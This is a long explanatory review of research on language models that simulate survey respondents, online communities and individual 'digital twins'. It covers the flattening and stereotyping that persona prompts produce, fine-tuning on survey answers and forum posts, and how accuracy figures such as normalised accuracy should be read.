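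Raters also tend to prefer conventional text. Even when two answers are equally correct, they favour the one to which a base model assigns a higher probability, according to research reviewed in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), and collecting more ratings doesn't remove this bias. Model families differ in the training stage at which they lose the most variety. Some lose it during fine-tuning on example answers, before raters compare any pairs of answers.

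The loss extends to questions that have nothing to do with politics or identity. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, tested ten open models on tasks where people differ a good deal, such as choosing the colour that best goes with "chalk" or "obligation". In the colour task, no model matched the variety of the human answers, and models tuned on preferences mostly had no more variety than their untuned versions. Adding unrelated, shuffled text to the prompt increased variety more than personas or temperature did, but this variety is a poor substitute for real disagreement because random text contains no information about why people differ.

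*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of two ways to predict public opinion with language models. It tested three base models and their tuned versions on 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey. In one test, the models answered in free text as individual participants, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's answer options. In the other, the models directly estimated what percentage of people would choose each option. The table shows the average share of real respondents who would have to change their answers to match the model's result.

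| | Playing individual participants | Estimating percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 25–27% | 22–28% |
| Tuned models | 37–46% | 19–29% |
| Even split between options | 27% | 27% |

When they played participants, the tuned models did much worse than an even split. Their replies were 8 to 14 times as repetitive as those of the base models, despite a high temperature of 1.5. The base models were hardly better than an even split on this measure, but when they missed, they usually put people near the right point on the scale. Claude Opus 4.6, a tuned commercial model that took only the estimation test, had the lowest error, at 14%. So a tuned model may have learned a fair amount about how opinion is spread and still fail to reproduce it when playing one person at a time. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that the model may be playing an assistant who is playing a participant, but they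 can't rule out that tuning makes all output less varied.

### Flatter groups with wider gaps

The tuned models in that comparison also roughly doubled the differences between groups, while the base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size. It may seem strange that the more repetitive models produced the larger differences. But variation within groups and variation between them are separate quantities, and they add up to the total:

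total variance = Σₖ *wₖσₖ*² + Σₖ *wₖ*(*μₖ* − *μ*)²

Here *wₖ* is group *k*'s share of the population, *σₖ*² is the variance of its members' answers, *μₖ* is their average answer, and *μ* is the average for everyone. The first sum measures disagreement within groups, and the second measures how far apart the group averages are. Flattening lowers the first sum but does not necessarily lower the second.

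Suppose two groups of four people rate a policy from 0 to 10, and a model then simulates them.

| | Group A | Group B | Overall average | Variance within groups | Variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 0.25 |
| Model | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 6, 7, 7, 8 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 |

The model gets the overall average exactly right, but it widens the gap between the groups' averages from 1 point to 3 and cuts the variance within each group by nine tenths. In the simulation, every member of group B rates the policy higher than every member of group A does, whereas among the real people, half of group A rated it at least 6 and someone in group B rated it 3.

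Eta-squared (η²) is the share of all variation that group membership accounts for, calculated by dividing the variance between groups by the total variance. In the example, it rises from 5% to 82%. Chen and colleagues calculated it for real survey answers and for their four models' answers. Political views accounted for about 10% of the real variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but for 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the real figure was about 1.5%, and the models' figure reached about 67%.

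η² can be high because a model exaggerates the gap between groups or because it makes each group's members too alike. If the model in the example had kept the real 1-point gap and only made each group's members more alike, η² would still have risen to 33%. Chen and colleagues therefore measured the gaps separately, and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically made them 2.3 times too large on the American survey and 2.5 times on the international one. In one extreme case, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether government should provide for everyone, but the model predicted a difference of 74 points.

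This explains how Pew could find both exaggerated divisions and near-unanimous groups in the same data. But tuning doesn't always widen the gaps between groups. Verasight also used a tuned commercial model, and its personas understated those gaps.

### When a label explains every opinion

A real person's opinion of banks may come from an overdraft fee, a cousin who works in one, or a mortgage that went badly. A persona prompt leaves these experiences out, and if it mentions only race and party, those are the only facts about the person that can shape the answer. Whatever the question is about, a persona prompt encourages essentialising, which means treating an identity as a fixed trait that determines what people think.

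*A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked 126 Americans six open questions about themselves, such as what their average day was like. It put the same questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, using personas that matched the participants. People of every race wrote mostly about work, family and other people. The models often used words like "heritage" and "resilience", and Hispanic personas often mentioned an "abuela" (grandmother). Race stayed prominent even when the prompt also gave the person's age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. The models' tone was also flattering, with Hispanic personas averaging 0.81 on a scale of positive sentiment, compared with 0.48 for Hispanic participants. The comparison isn't quite even, since the prompts mentioned race and the six questions did not, but a persona prompt has to mention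 the identity somehow.

In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) gave eight models prompts that named two or three identities at once and compared the results with 15 Pew surveys. They found that among real people, the effects of two identities roughly add up. If Black Americans were 10 points more likely than average to choose an answer, and Republicans were 6 points less likely, then Black Republicans would be about 4 points more likely.

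The models mostly responded to one identity and ignored the other. Rennard and Xypolopoulos detected this from the models' errors. Each identity on its own produces a characteristic error, so a model that used both should make both errors together. In 75% to 82% of cases, the error for the pair looked more like the error for just one of the identities. For GPT-4o-mini the figure was 78%. Allowing for random noise, it would have been about 40% if the model had combined the identities properly and 84% if it had always dropped one. Telling a model to combine both identities or to reason step by step did not help.

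The models too often ignored race and religion, the identities with the strongest effects on real opinion, even in a survey about racial issues. In GPT-4o-mini, this mainly affected minorities. It tended to ignore that a persona was Black, Hispanic, Asian, Jewish or atheist, but not that a persona was White. Race can therefore dominate how a persona talks about itself without affecting its survey answers. For example, a Black Republican persona might mention heritage in every paragraph but answer the survey like any other Republican.

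Assistant training doesn't seem to be why models neglect race and religion. In the two model families where Rennard and Xypolopoulos could compare versions, the base models already neglected both, and tuning made no significant difference.

Better prompts can reduce stereotypes in free text. Lutz, Sen and colleagues tested nine kinds of persona prompt on five open models in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025). The models produced fewer stereotypes when the prompt used a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia", instead of "a Hispanic woman", or when it presented the person's details as an interview. Both changes also brought survey answers closer to those of real people. But non-binary personas still gave the least varied self-descriptions, and up to 10.5% of the answers for Hispanic personas weren't in English, even though every prompt was in English.

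Researchers who only want a wide range of ideas, for example to find problems with a product, can leave out demographic labels. Wang and colleagues found that all four models they tested could give their widest range of answers without them. Personas with random details, such as a pet's name and a favourite meal, worked best on three of the models.

### Communities that write little online

In 2021, the International Telecommunication Union estimated that 37% of the world's population had never used the internet. Wang and colleagues cite this figure and note that training text also under-represents cultures that pass on knowledge mainly by speaking. If a community writes little, most of the text that names it comes from other people, which makes misportrayal more likely. Training does little to correct the error because a model's penalty is averaged over all its text, so the model could be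 badly wrong about one passage in a million with almost no effect on the penalty.

There is less direct evidence for this cause than for the others because researchers can't easily measure how much a community has written. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that people aged 65 or older were among the Americans whom models' default answers represented worst. Older people write less online than younger ones, which could explain the result, but post-training could also have moved the models away from their views.

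Writing a lot doesn't guarantee that a community will be portrayed well either. White Americans have produced a huge amount of text, yet the models' answers about what being White is like still resembled those of outsiders in 23 of 24 comparisons. A good portrayal requires text in which members write *as* members, and a small community with a busy forum may have more of this than a large one whose members seldom mention what they have in common.

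### Do newer models keep these faults?

Wang and colleagues predicted that newer models would keep misportraying and flattening groups as long as developers trained them on the same kind of online text with the same objective. They made no claim about models trained in other ways, such as on text labelled with its authors' identities.

Later evidence supports them on flattening, with some qualifications. In a preregistered test from November 2026, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, simulated respondents still agreed with one another more than people did. But the simulated respondents ranked 22 questions by average answer fairly well (a correlation of 0.71). For three of the four group divisions tested, they also predicted which questions would separate the groups and in which direction. This could help someone choose survey questions.

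Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared whole people instead of single questions. They treated each person's answers to 100 questions as one point and measured how far real people were from the nearest simulated person. A score of 1 means that the simulated people are as close as another sample of real people would be. Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37 on two American surveys. A simple program that picked each answer separately, without trying to build a coherent person, scored 1.16 and 1.25, though it used the real totals for each question, which the models were not given. Llama 3.3 70B's simulated people clustered around typical profiles, while on one survey Qwen3.5-9B produced combinations of answers unlike anyone's. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came closer to the simple program or beat it in some settings, but no model beat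 a program that also used data on which answers tend to go together.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos report one result that goes against flattening, in which the simulated answers within each group were more spread out than the real ones. They mainly asked models to divide 1,000 imaginary people among the options, and an uncertain model may spread them widely. The method therefore matters as much as the model, since role-played individuals tend to be too alike, while estimated percentages can be too even.

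In their study, GPT-5.5's error was 34% to 38% lower than GPT-4o-mini's on two of the surveys. But its error for a pair of identities resembled the error for just one of them in 79% of cases, about as often as the older model's did. The figure for Claude Sonnet 5 was 78%. Better models may estimate the views of each single group more accurately and still fail to combine those estimates. Chen and colleagues found that the larger Claude model they tested exaggerated the importance of demographics more than the smaller one did.

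In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues compared five open models with 193 human annotators who rated 50 groups defined by combinations of identities. The models rated historically marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and rated White, cisgender, heterosexual men more positively. The average distance between the models' ratings and people's was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline calculated from the human ratings alone. In all five models, accuracy also varied too much by disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status to pass the study's fairness threshold.

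These annotators were rating groups, not describing their own lives, so the study doesn't show whether models sound like members or like outsiders. It did find that models can be harsher about a group than the people rating it. The surveys that Rennard and Xypolopoulos and Kumagae and Kaneko used don't show this either, because they include no outsiders trying to answer as members would. The prediction about misportrayal therefore has less support than the one about flattening. Testing it properly would mean repeating the original comparison with current models, including the 100 people with impaired vision and the 100 others who tried to answer as people with impaired vision would.

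## Training a model on a community's own writing

A developer can fine-tune a model on material from a community instead of relying on what the model already associates with the group's label. The developer collects this material, arranges it as situations paired with the responses that should follow, and trains the model until it gives those responses a high probability. The developer then asks the model questions that were not in the training examples.

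What the model learns depends on the training data. Posts show it how members write and which topics they raise. Members' judgements of text, such as upvotes on a forum, show it which replies the community prefers. Survey results show it what share of a group chose each answer.

### Training on survey answers

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, introduced SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 questions from two long-running American surveys, with about 70,000 records of how a particular group answered a particular question. During training, the model reads a description of a group, such as people living in the South, and a question. It then receives a penalty:

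Σₐ *p*(*a*) log(*p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*))

Here *p*(*a*) is the share of the group that chose answer *a*, and *q*(*a*) is the model's probability for that answer. The penalty is zero when the two match for every answer, and especially large when the model gives a low probability to an answer that many people chose. Because *p*(*a*) is a share of people rather than of text, someone who posts all day counts no more than someone who never posts.

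Suh and colleagues trained four models on 3,229 Pew questions, then tested them on other Pew questions and on 133 from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. They measured how far the predicted answers would have to move along the response scale to match the real results. For Llama-3-70B, training reduced this distance from 0.138 with the best prompt to 0.094 on the Pew questions, and from 0.160 to 0.096 on the General Social Survey questions. For samples of the real participants, the distances were 0.031 and 0.033. Training therefore closed 40% to 50% of the gap between prompting the model and asking another sample of people.

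Other projects also report gains. *AlignSurvey* (2025) trained models on general social text and then on survey tasks, which raised accuracy by about 10 to 15 percentage points. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions* trained models on country-level results. These models beat other methods even on countries absent from training, though the best of them still struggled with new questions. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, 2025) reports that training on experimental data reduced one measure of demographic bias by 10.6%.

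Skill at predicting surveys may not carry over to online communities. *MindVote* (Mao, Tao and Wang) tested models on 3,918 polls from Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo, half of them translations. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and predicting an even split scores 0.701, the SubPOP version of Llama-3-70B, which was trained on surveys, scored 0.805 and the ordinary chat version scored 0.844. The two smaller SubPOP models also scored lower than their chat counterparts. The comparison is not quite fair, because the SubPOP models started from base versions and the test required them to follow detailed instructions, which chat models are trained to do.

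Training on survey data also requires a large survey that recorded who belonged to the group. It teaches a model what percentage of members chose each fixed answer, but it can't teach the model how members would express their views in their own words.

### Learning from what a community accepts

Few online communities have a survey of their own, but most have years of posts and votes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on judgements, takes pairs of replies, normally after someone has decided which is better, and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, argue that asking outsiders to judge replies for an eating-disorder support group could misrepresent the group's norms, and that asking its members could harm them. Their method, DGRO, infers the judgements from replies that the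 community has already accepted.

The method relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Gerard and Volkova found that accepted replies gather in dense regions of this space. To score a possible reply to a post, the software finds the *k* earlier posts most like it and looks at the replies the community accepted there. The score is

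density(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σⱼ exp(−‖*x* − *xⱼ*‖² / 2*σ*²)

where *x* is the embedding of the possible reply, each *xⱼ* is the embedding of an accepted one, ‖*x* − *xⱼ*‖ is the distance between them, and *σ* sets how quickly influence fades with distance. If *σ* is 1, an accepted reply at distance 1 adds 0.61 to the sum, and one at distance 3 adds only 0.01. A reply therefore scores well if it resembles many replies that the community accepted in similar situations. The software labels the higher-scoring reply in each pair as the better one, and DPO does the rest.

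Gerard and Volkova first checked the score against real votes in seven subreddits. Given two replies, the score picked the one that members preferred 57% to 72% of the time, compared with 65% to 80% for a model trained on human preferences. The score was more accurate when members agreed more strongly. A version that ignored the situation was less accurate, at 49% to 68%.

In this check, however, the reference replies included ones that had lost the vote. The score therefore measured how typical a reply was, and typical replies happened to be somewhat more popular. Training on such a score could hide real disagreement within a community by suppressing minority views. Suppose that 70 of 100 accepted replies recommend seeing a doctor and 30 describe coping alone, in two equally tight clusters that lie far apart. A typical reply from the larger cluster would beat a typical reply from the smaller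 one every time, not 70% of the time. Gerard and Volkova show a plot in which the trained model's replies to one forum are spread out among the real ones, but they offer it only as an illustration.

The researchers then used DGRO to train a small model, Pythia-2.8B, on text from eating-disorder communities on three kinds of platform and from Russian-language groups documenting a conflict. Three language models judged which replies were more relevant and authentic. They preferred the DGRO model's replies in 60% to 66% of comparisons with the same model prompted with example posts. Against a model fine-tuned on the posts in the ordinary way, the figure was only 54% to 58%, where 50% would mean no difference. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on the community's text, rather than from using DGRO to do it.

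The model judges agreed with the majority of three experts in 78% of 200 test cases. However, using models as judges has problems, and the study did not ask members whether the replies sounded like them. The method can also fail badly when none of the possible replies fits. In an eating-disorder community's discussion about the safety of a weight-loss drug, it ranked a generic description of the keto diet above a confused question from a supposed pharmacist. Advice about a restrictive diet could do harm in such a community.

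### Old posts or a lasting outlook

In *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025) tested whether a model trained on a community's old posts could apply the community's outlook to an event it had no information about, rather than only repeat the posts. They call this epistemic stance transfer. An epistemic stance is a community's usual way of handling uncertain claims, such as demanding evidence or trusting officials.

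The researchers used about 97,000 Telegram posts by Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers from early 2022, and posts by American conservatives and liberals from 2024. They trained models on posts written before an event, then suppressed the parts of each model that held knowledge of that event. Accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions about the killings of civilians in Bucha fell from 92.3% to 1.3%, and one model described a town in Austria when asked what had happened in Bucha.

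The researchers next gave the models vague reports of the event and sorted the models' responses by stance. For Russian bloggers writing about Bucha, the categories were calling the event staged, citing official denials, and doing neither. The table shows how far each model's mix of stances was from the community's real mix, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

| How the model was prepared | Russian, Bucha | Ukrainian, Bucha | Russian, Mariupol theatre | Ukrainian, Mariupol theatre |
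|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the community's posts | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Short persona prompt | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Adapted to the opposing community | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Not adapted to any community | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

The fine-tuned models can't have been repeating posts about the event, so they did learn something more general. But telling a model it was "a Russian military blogger" worked almost as well. The models' training data probably included a lot about how each side responds to accusations, and deleting one event would not remove that. Fine-tuning might help more with a community that outsiders rarely write about, but this study doesn't test one.

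*Handle with CARE* shows that matching a community's overall mix of reactions is also easier than predicting its reaction to a particular event. Its benchmark contains 9,947 highly voted comments on 2,166 news articles about COVID-19. Two Gemini models that had not been trained on the communities wrote comments on the same articles, first with no information about the community, then with its name, and finally with its description and an instruction to reason step by step.

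Gemini 3.1 Pro became much better at ranking the 207 communities by how positive or negative they were overall when it was given each community's name. But it matched the attitude towards each article only slightly more often, rising from 59% to 63%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 63% to 62%. The models had limited room to improve on attitude, because members disagreed and even the most upvoted real comment scored only 68%. They had more room to improve on tone. Counting synonyms as matches, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the tone of a real comment 36% of the time without the name and 42% with it, but the name improved results for 95 communities and made them worse for 75.

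A model can match how often a community uses sarcasm without using it in the right places. About 23% of real comments were sarcastic, compared with 36% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's when it wasn't told the community. When the model reasoned about the community, its rate fell to 23%, but its tone matched real comments less often than when it was given only the community's name.

### Recognising what members value

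A model arguably has to recognise what a community would welcome before it can write it. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan et al., 2026) tested whether models can recognise such comments, using 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits. Half had scores in their community's top 5%, and the rest came from below the 70th percentile. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen popular comment above a randomly chosen less popular one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

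| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted with the community's description and the preceding comment | 0.62 |
| Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned, with the same context | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, trained on all 15 communities together | 0.73 |
| ModernBERT, trained separately on each community | 0.74 |

ModernBERT is a small model that classifies text instead of writing it. With basic prompts, the chat models rejected more than 80% of the comments that communities valued. Goyal and colleagues examined 150 of GPT-4o's errors and found that it often penalised swearing, short jokes and references only members would understand, apparently because it was judging comments by an assistant's standards.

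This is good evidence for training over prompting, at least with those models, but weaker evidence that a model has to learn each community separately. Goyal and colleagues stress the advantage of local training, but for their best model that advantage was only 0.01. The comments date from 2016 and 2017, so the trained models learned the tastes of that period.

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 models on 12,149 tasks from 6,919 Reddit communities. When models had to choose the reply a community liked best from about four options, the most accurate model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time. Accuracy was lower in communities with fewer subscribers.

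GPT-4o named the community behind a set of replies and votes with 84% accuracy. It kept 92% of that accuracy when Lin and Wei hid the votes, which suggests that it mostly identified communities by topic. A model can identify a diabetes forum this way even if it can't predict what people on that forum think.

### Who is missing from the posts

Training on forum posts gives the most frequent posters extra weight. Suppose that 20% of the people with an illness distrust a treatment and write ten posts a year each, while the other 80% trust it and write one. Distrust would then fill 71% of the posts:

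(0.2 × 10) / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.71

Collecting ten more years of posts wouldn't help if the same people kept writing them.

Moderators and voters then change the record further. Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that acceptance reflects active members, moderators and the platform's design, while people who only read or have left contribute nothing. In an eating-disorder group, those who left might include some who recovered and some whom the group made worse. A model trained on the remaining posts would learn from neither, though newcomers might need to hear from both. Organised voting could also distort what the model learns, and DGRO has no built-in way to correct a harmful norm. For these reasons, Gerard and Volkova recommend DGRO for studying communities but do not consider it ready for deployment.

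The benchmarks can't reveal this bias toward popular comments because they have it too. VASTU excludes deleted comments and treats a comment's high score as a sign of what the community values. CARE keeps at most five of the highest-voted comments on each post. A model could do perfectly on either benchmark without representing the views of any member whom the others voted down.

People who post in a forum about an identity differ from the wider population with that identity. A model trained on r/AskWomen, one of VASTU's communities, learns what people on that forum write and reward, and most women have never posted there. Such a model can still be useful, for example to help a moderator find comments that regular members would appreciate. But a developer who wants to present it as speaking for women would need evidence from women outside the forum.

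## Simulating individuals from interviews with them

Researchers can select people, interview each one at length, and have a model imitate each one individually, instead of relying on forum posts, which come from whoever chose to write them. Here, a "digital twin" is a synthetic respondent built from one real person's interview or earlier answers. Pew uses the term more broadly.

A twin imitates one particular person, so researchers can check its answer by asking that person the same question. A persona such as "a 52-year-old Black woman in Atlanta" is harder to check. It fits thousands of people who disagree with one another, so no single answer from it is right or wrong.

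### From an interview to a twin

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built the best-known digital twins for *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. Each participant, an adult living in the United States, talked with an AI interviewer for two hours. The interviewer followed a script that sociologists had written for an earlier study, the American Voices Project. The questions ranged from the participant's life story to their views on race and policing. After each reply, the interviewer either asked a follow-up question of its own or moved on to the next scripted one. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words.

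To ask a twin a new question, software puts the whole interview transcript in the prompt, tells the model to imitate the person, and adds the question. The same model can simulate every participant.

Developers can also have a model comment on the transcript as a psychologist or an economist might, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025). If a woman mentions that she pays every bill the day it arrives, the model, commenting as an economist, might note that she avoids financial risk. That note could help predict her answer to a question about investing, which the interview never covered. But the note is the model's guess, and she might disagree with it.

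Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that a two-hour interview comes nowhere near capturing a whole person but does seem to be enough to get a sense of their attitudes (*Can a Generative AI Agent Accurately Mimic My Personality?*).

### What 85% means

After the interview, participants answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey and took a 44-item personality test. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The final sample was 1,052 people.

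The repeat matters because people don't always give the same answer twice, and it seems unfair to expect a twin to predict someone better than they can repeat themselves. Park and colleagues therefore report normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = share of the person's answers that the twin matches / share of those answers that the person repeats two weeks later

The digital twins matched 68.85% of participants' answers on the General Social Survey, while participants gave the same answer 81.25% of the time when they took the survey again. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, the study's best-known result.

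The twins gave the wrong answer to 31% of the questions, or about 55 of the 177, despite their normalised accuracy of 0.85. Random guessing would have matched 27%, a normalised accuracy of 0.33, so only normalised scores above about a third are better than chance. Personas that included only age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, or roughly 58% before normalising. The two-hour interview therefore improved raw accuracy by about 11 percentage points, or 20 questions.

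Dividing by consistency can also give a less accurate twin a higher score. If one person repeats 90% of her answers and her twin matches 72%, the twin scores 0.80. If another person repeats only 70% and his twin matches 60%, the twin scores 0.86. Low consistency would therefore raise the twins' scores in a community where people find the questions confusing or badly translated.

A score can exceed 1. Someone who would answer "agree" 80% of the time and "disagree" the rest gives the same answer twice only 68% of the time. A twin that always said "agree" would match that person 80% of the time and score 1.18 (80/68), even though its answers wouldn't reflect the person's ambivalence.

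The other tests gave mixed results. On personality, the twins' normalised correlation with participants was 0.80, compared with 0.55 for demographic personas but 0.75 for personas based on a short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves. In the economic games, the twins' correlation was 0.66, and their average error was no lower than that of the simpler personas.

In the experiments, the twins and the human participants reproduced the same four results and failed to reproduce the fifth. The twins' effect sizes had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ones, but that is based on only five experiments, and demographic personas reached 0.93. The twins' effects were also too large. In an experiment on power and trust, the effect was 0.33 standard deviations among people and 2.97 among their twins.

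### Interviews, surveys or both

In April 2026, the team released a revised version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, retitled *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*. It compares twins built from different kinds of information, again testing them on General Social Survey questions that were not part of that information.

| What the model received | Normalised accuracy |
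|---|---|
| Demographics only | 74% |
| Survey answers | 82% |
| Interview | 83% |
| Interview and survey answers | 86% |

The first version concluded that interviews clearly beat survey answers, by 0.85 to 0.76, though it had tested the survey-based twins on only 100 people. The gap is now one point. The survey-based twins may have benefited from seeing answers to other questions from the same survey. Still, an organisation that already has detailed survey answers from its members may gain little by adding two-hour interviews, at least for predicting more answers of the same kind. The interview-based twins' lead over demographic personas has also shrunk, from 14 points to 9.

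Two tests in the first version help explain why the source matters so little. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, normalised accuracy fell only to 0.79. When they replaced the transcript with bullet points that kept the facts but not the person's way of speaking, accuracy was 0.83. The model seems to need a moderate number of facts about a person, and how the person expressed them doesn't much matter.

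### Smaller gaps between groups

Interviews also made accuracy more even across groups. The first version measured this as the difference in accuracy between the groups the model predicted best and worst.

| Test | Ideology: demographics only | Ideology: interview | Race: demographics only | Race: interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (percentage points) | 12.35 | 7.85 | 3.33 | 2.08 |
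| Personality (correlation) | 0.165 | 0.063 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Economic games (correlation) | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.043 | 0.040 |

On the General Social Survey, the racial and ideological gaps in accuracy both fell by more than a third. The revised version of the paper still reports that both shrank, and gaps between men and women were small to begin with. This is an advantage over persona prompting, which tends to be least accurate for minorities. The model presumably relies less on a person's race or party when it has an interview to draw on.

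But one group can be represented less well than another even when there is no accuracy gap between their twins. For example, if the twins of White participants make errors in all directions, the errors partly cancel out in the group's average, but if the twins of Black participants all err towards the same stereotype, their errors move the group's average towards it.

### A harder test

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested a different set of digital twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a particular article or accept an algorithm in hiring. They built each twin from one person's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people back for the new studies. In all, 1,784 people took part.

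They scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. They also measured correlation across people, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
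| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Twins built from hundreds of a person's own answers were slightly better than demographic personas at telling people apart, but their answers were hardly any closer to what each person said. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who have similar demographics and rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. The twins' answers put the two people in the right order, but each is still off by one point.

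The twins' answers were also closer to the demographic personas' answers than to those of the people they imitated. They varied less than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes, so personal data did not eliminate flattening. Changing the model, including to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't help much. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a later analysis of twins built from the same 500 questions. A few profile variables predicted these twins' answers better than they predicted the real people's.

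These results look much worse than the earlier ones partly because the baseline was harder to beat. The original demographic personas included four facts about each person, while those of Peng and colleagues included 14, among them party and religious attendance.

The two teams also calculated correlation differently. Park and colleagues calculated it across questions for each person. Because nearly everyone rates some things highly and others poorly, a twin can score well on that measure without capturing anything distinctive about the person. Correlation across people for each question removes this advantage, and is more useful for finding out which members of a community hold a view.

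A twin's accuracy probably also depends on how closely the interview topics match the test topics. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, note that the original interviews covered many of the same areas as the tests, such as political views and family background. They avoided this overlap by interviewing American homeowners about windows and doors, then using the twins to predict reactions to advertisements that nobody had discussed. For people who answered a fixed list of questions, adding the interview raised the accuracy of predicted ratings from 0.726 to 0.742. People said about 50% more to an AI interviewer that asked follow-up questions, but twins built from those interviews were no more accurate. Giving a twin the person's reaction to one similar advertisement improved its predicted ratings.

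Twins built and tested on the same survey can do much better. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 of its other questions. Their best correlation across people was 0.59, about three times that of Peng and colleagues. Adding more information about each person kept improving the results, but by less and less.

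A twin is therefore most useful for questions close to those the person it simulates has already answered. This is a problem for anyone studying a community's needs. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) found simulated people less reliable on questions about lived experience, self-assessment and details of a situation than on questions about family, values and religion. For example, a twin built from a refugee's life story may predict her politics fairly well but not whether the nearest clinic turned her away last week.

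### Predicting a change of mind

An interview records what someone thought on one day. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether models could predict how people's views would change. In the study, 391 people in the UK gave their position on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. They read three Reddit comments on each topic, then gave their position again, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Six models then simulated each participant.

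When the models received the person's real starting position, five of the six showed no overall lean, but they still misjudged individuals. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average lean, at 0.01 points, but its typical error per person was 0.82 points. The typical error ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 across the six models.

Without participants' real starting positions, none of the six models could reproduce where people began or reliably predict where they ended up. Even with those positions, the models changed their answers more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and mostly gave too many neutral answers. Their rankings of which comments were most convincing were almost unrelated to the participants' rankings.

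Pohl and colleagues gave the models demographic and personality profiles rather than interviews, and removing those profiles made no consistent difference. An interview could supply the missing starting position if it covered the topic, but the researchers didn't test that. The result is a bigger problem for simulated deliberation, where each round starts from the positions the model produced in the previous round. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors may build up from round to round, which they call simulation drift.

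### From individuals to a community

Businesses already use twins in large numbers. Simile, a company Joon Sung Park founded with two of his co-authors and others, supplied the American pharmacy company CVS Health with 400,000 twins for research on why patients don't take their medicine, according to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026).

Once researchers have a set of twins, they can add them up into any group they like, such as women over 60 or people without a job. The error in the group's average has two parts:

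twins' average − community's average = (twins' average − interviewees' average) + (interviewees' average − community's average)

How well the twins represent a community depends on how faithfully they imitate the people interviewed and on who those people were. Even faithful twins represent the community only if the interviewees do.

Suppose 70% of the residents of a refugee camp are on the official register, and 30% are new arrivals still waiting to join it. If 70% of registered residents and 40% of new arrivals say they have enough to eat, the figure for the whole camp is 61%. An agency that interviews only people on the register and builds perfect twins of them will report 70%. Weighting could correct this only if the agency had also interviewed some new arrivals and built twins of them.

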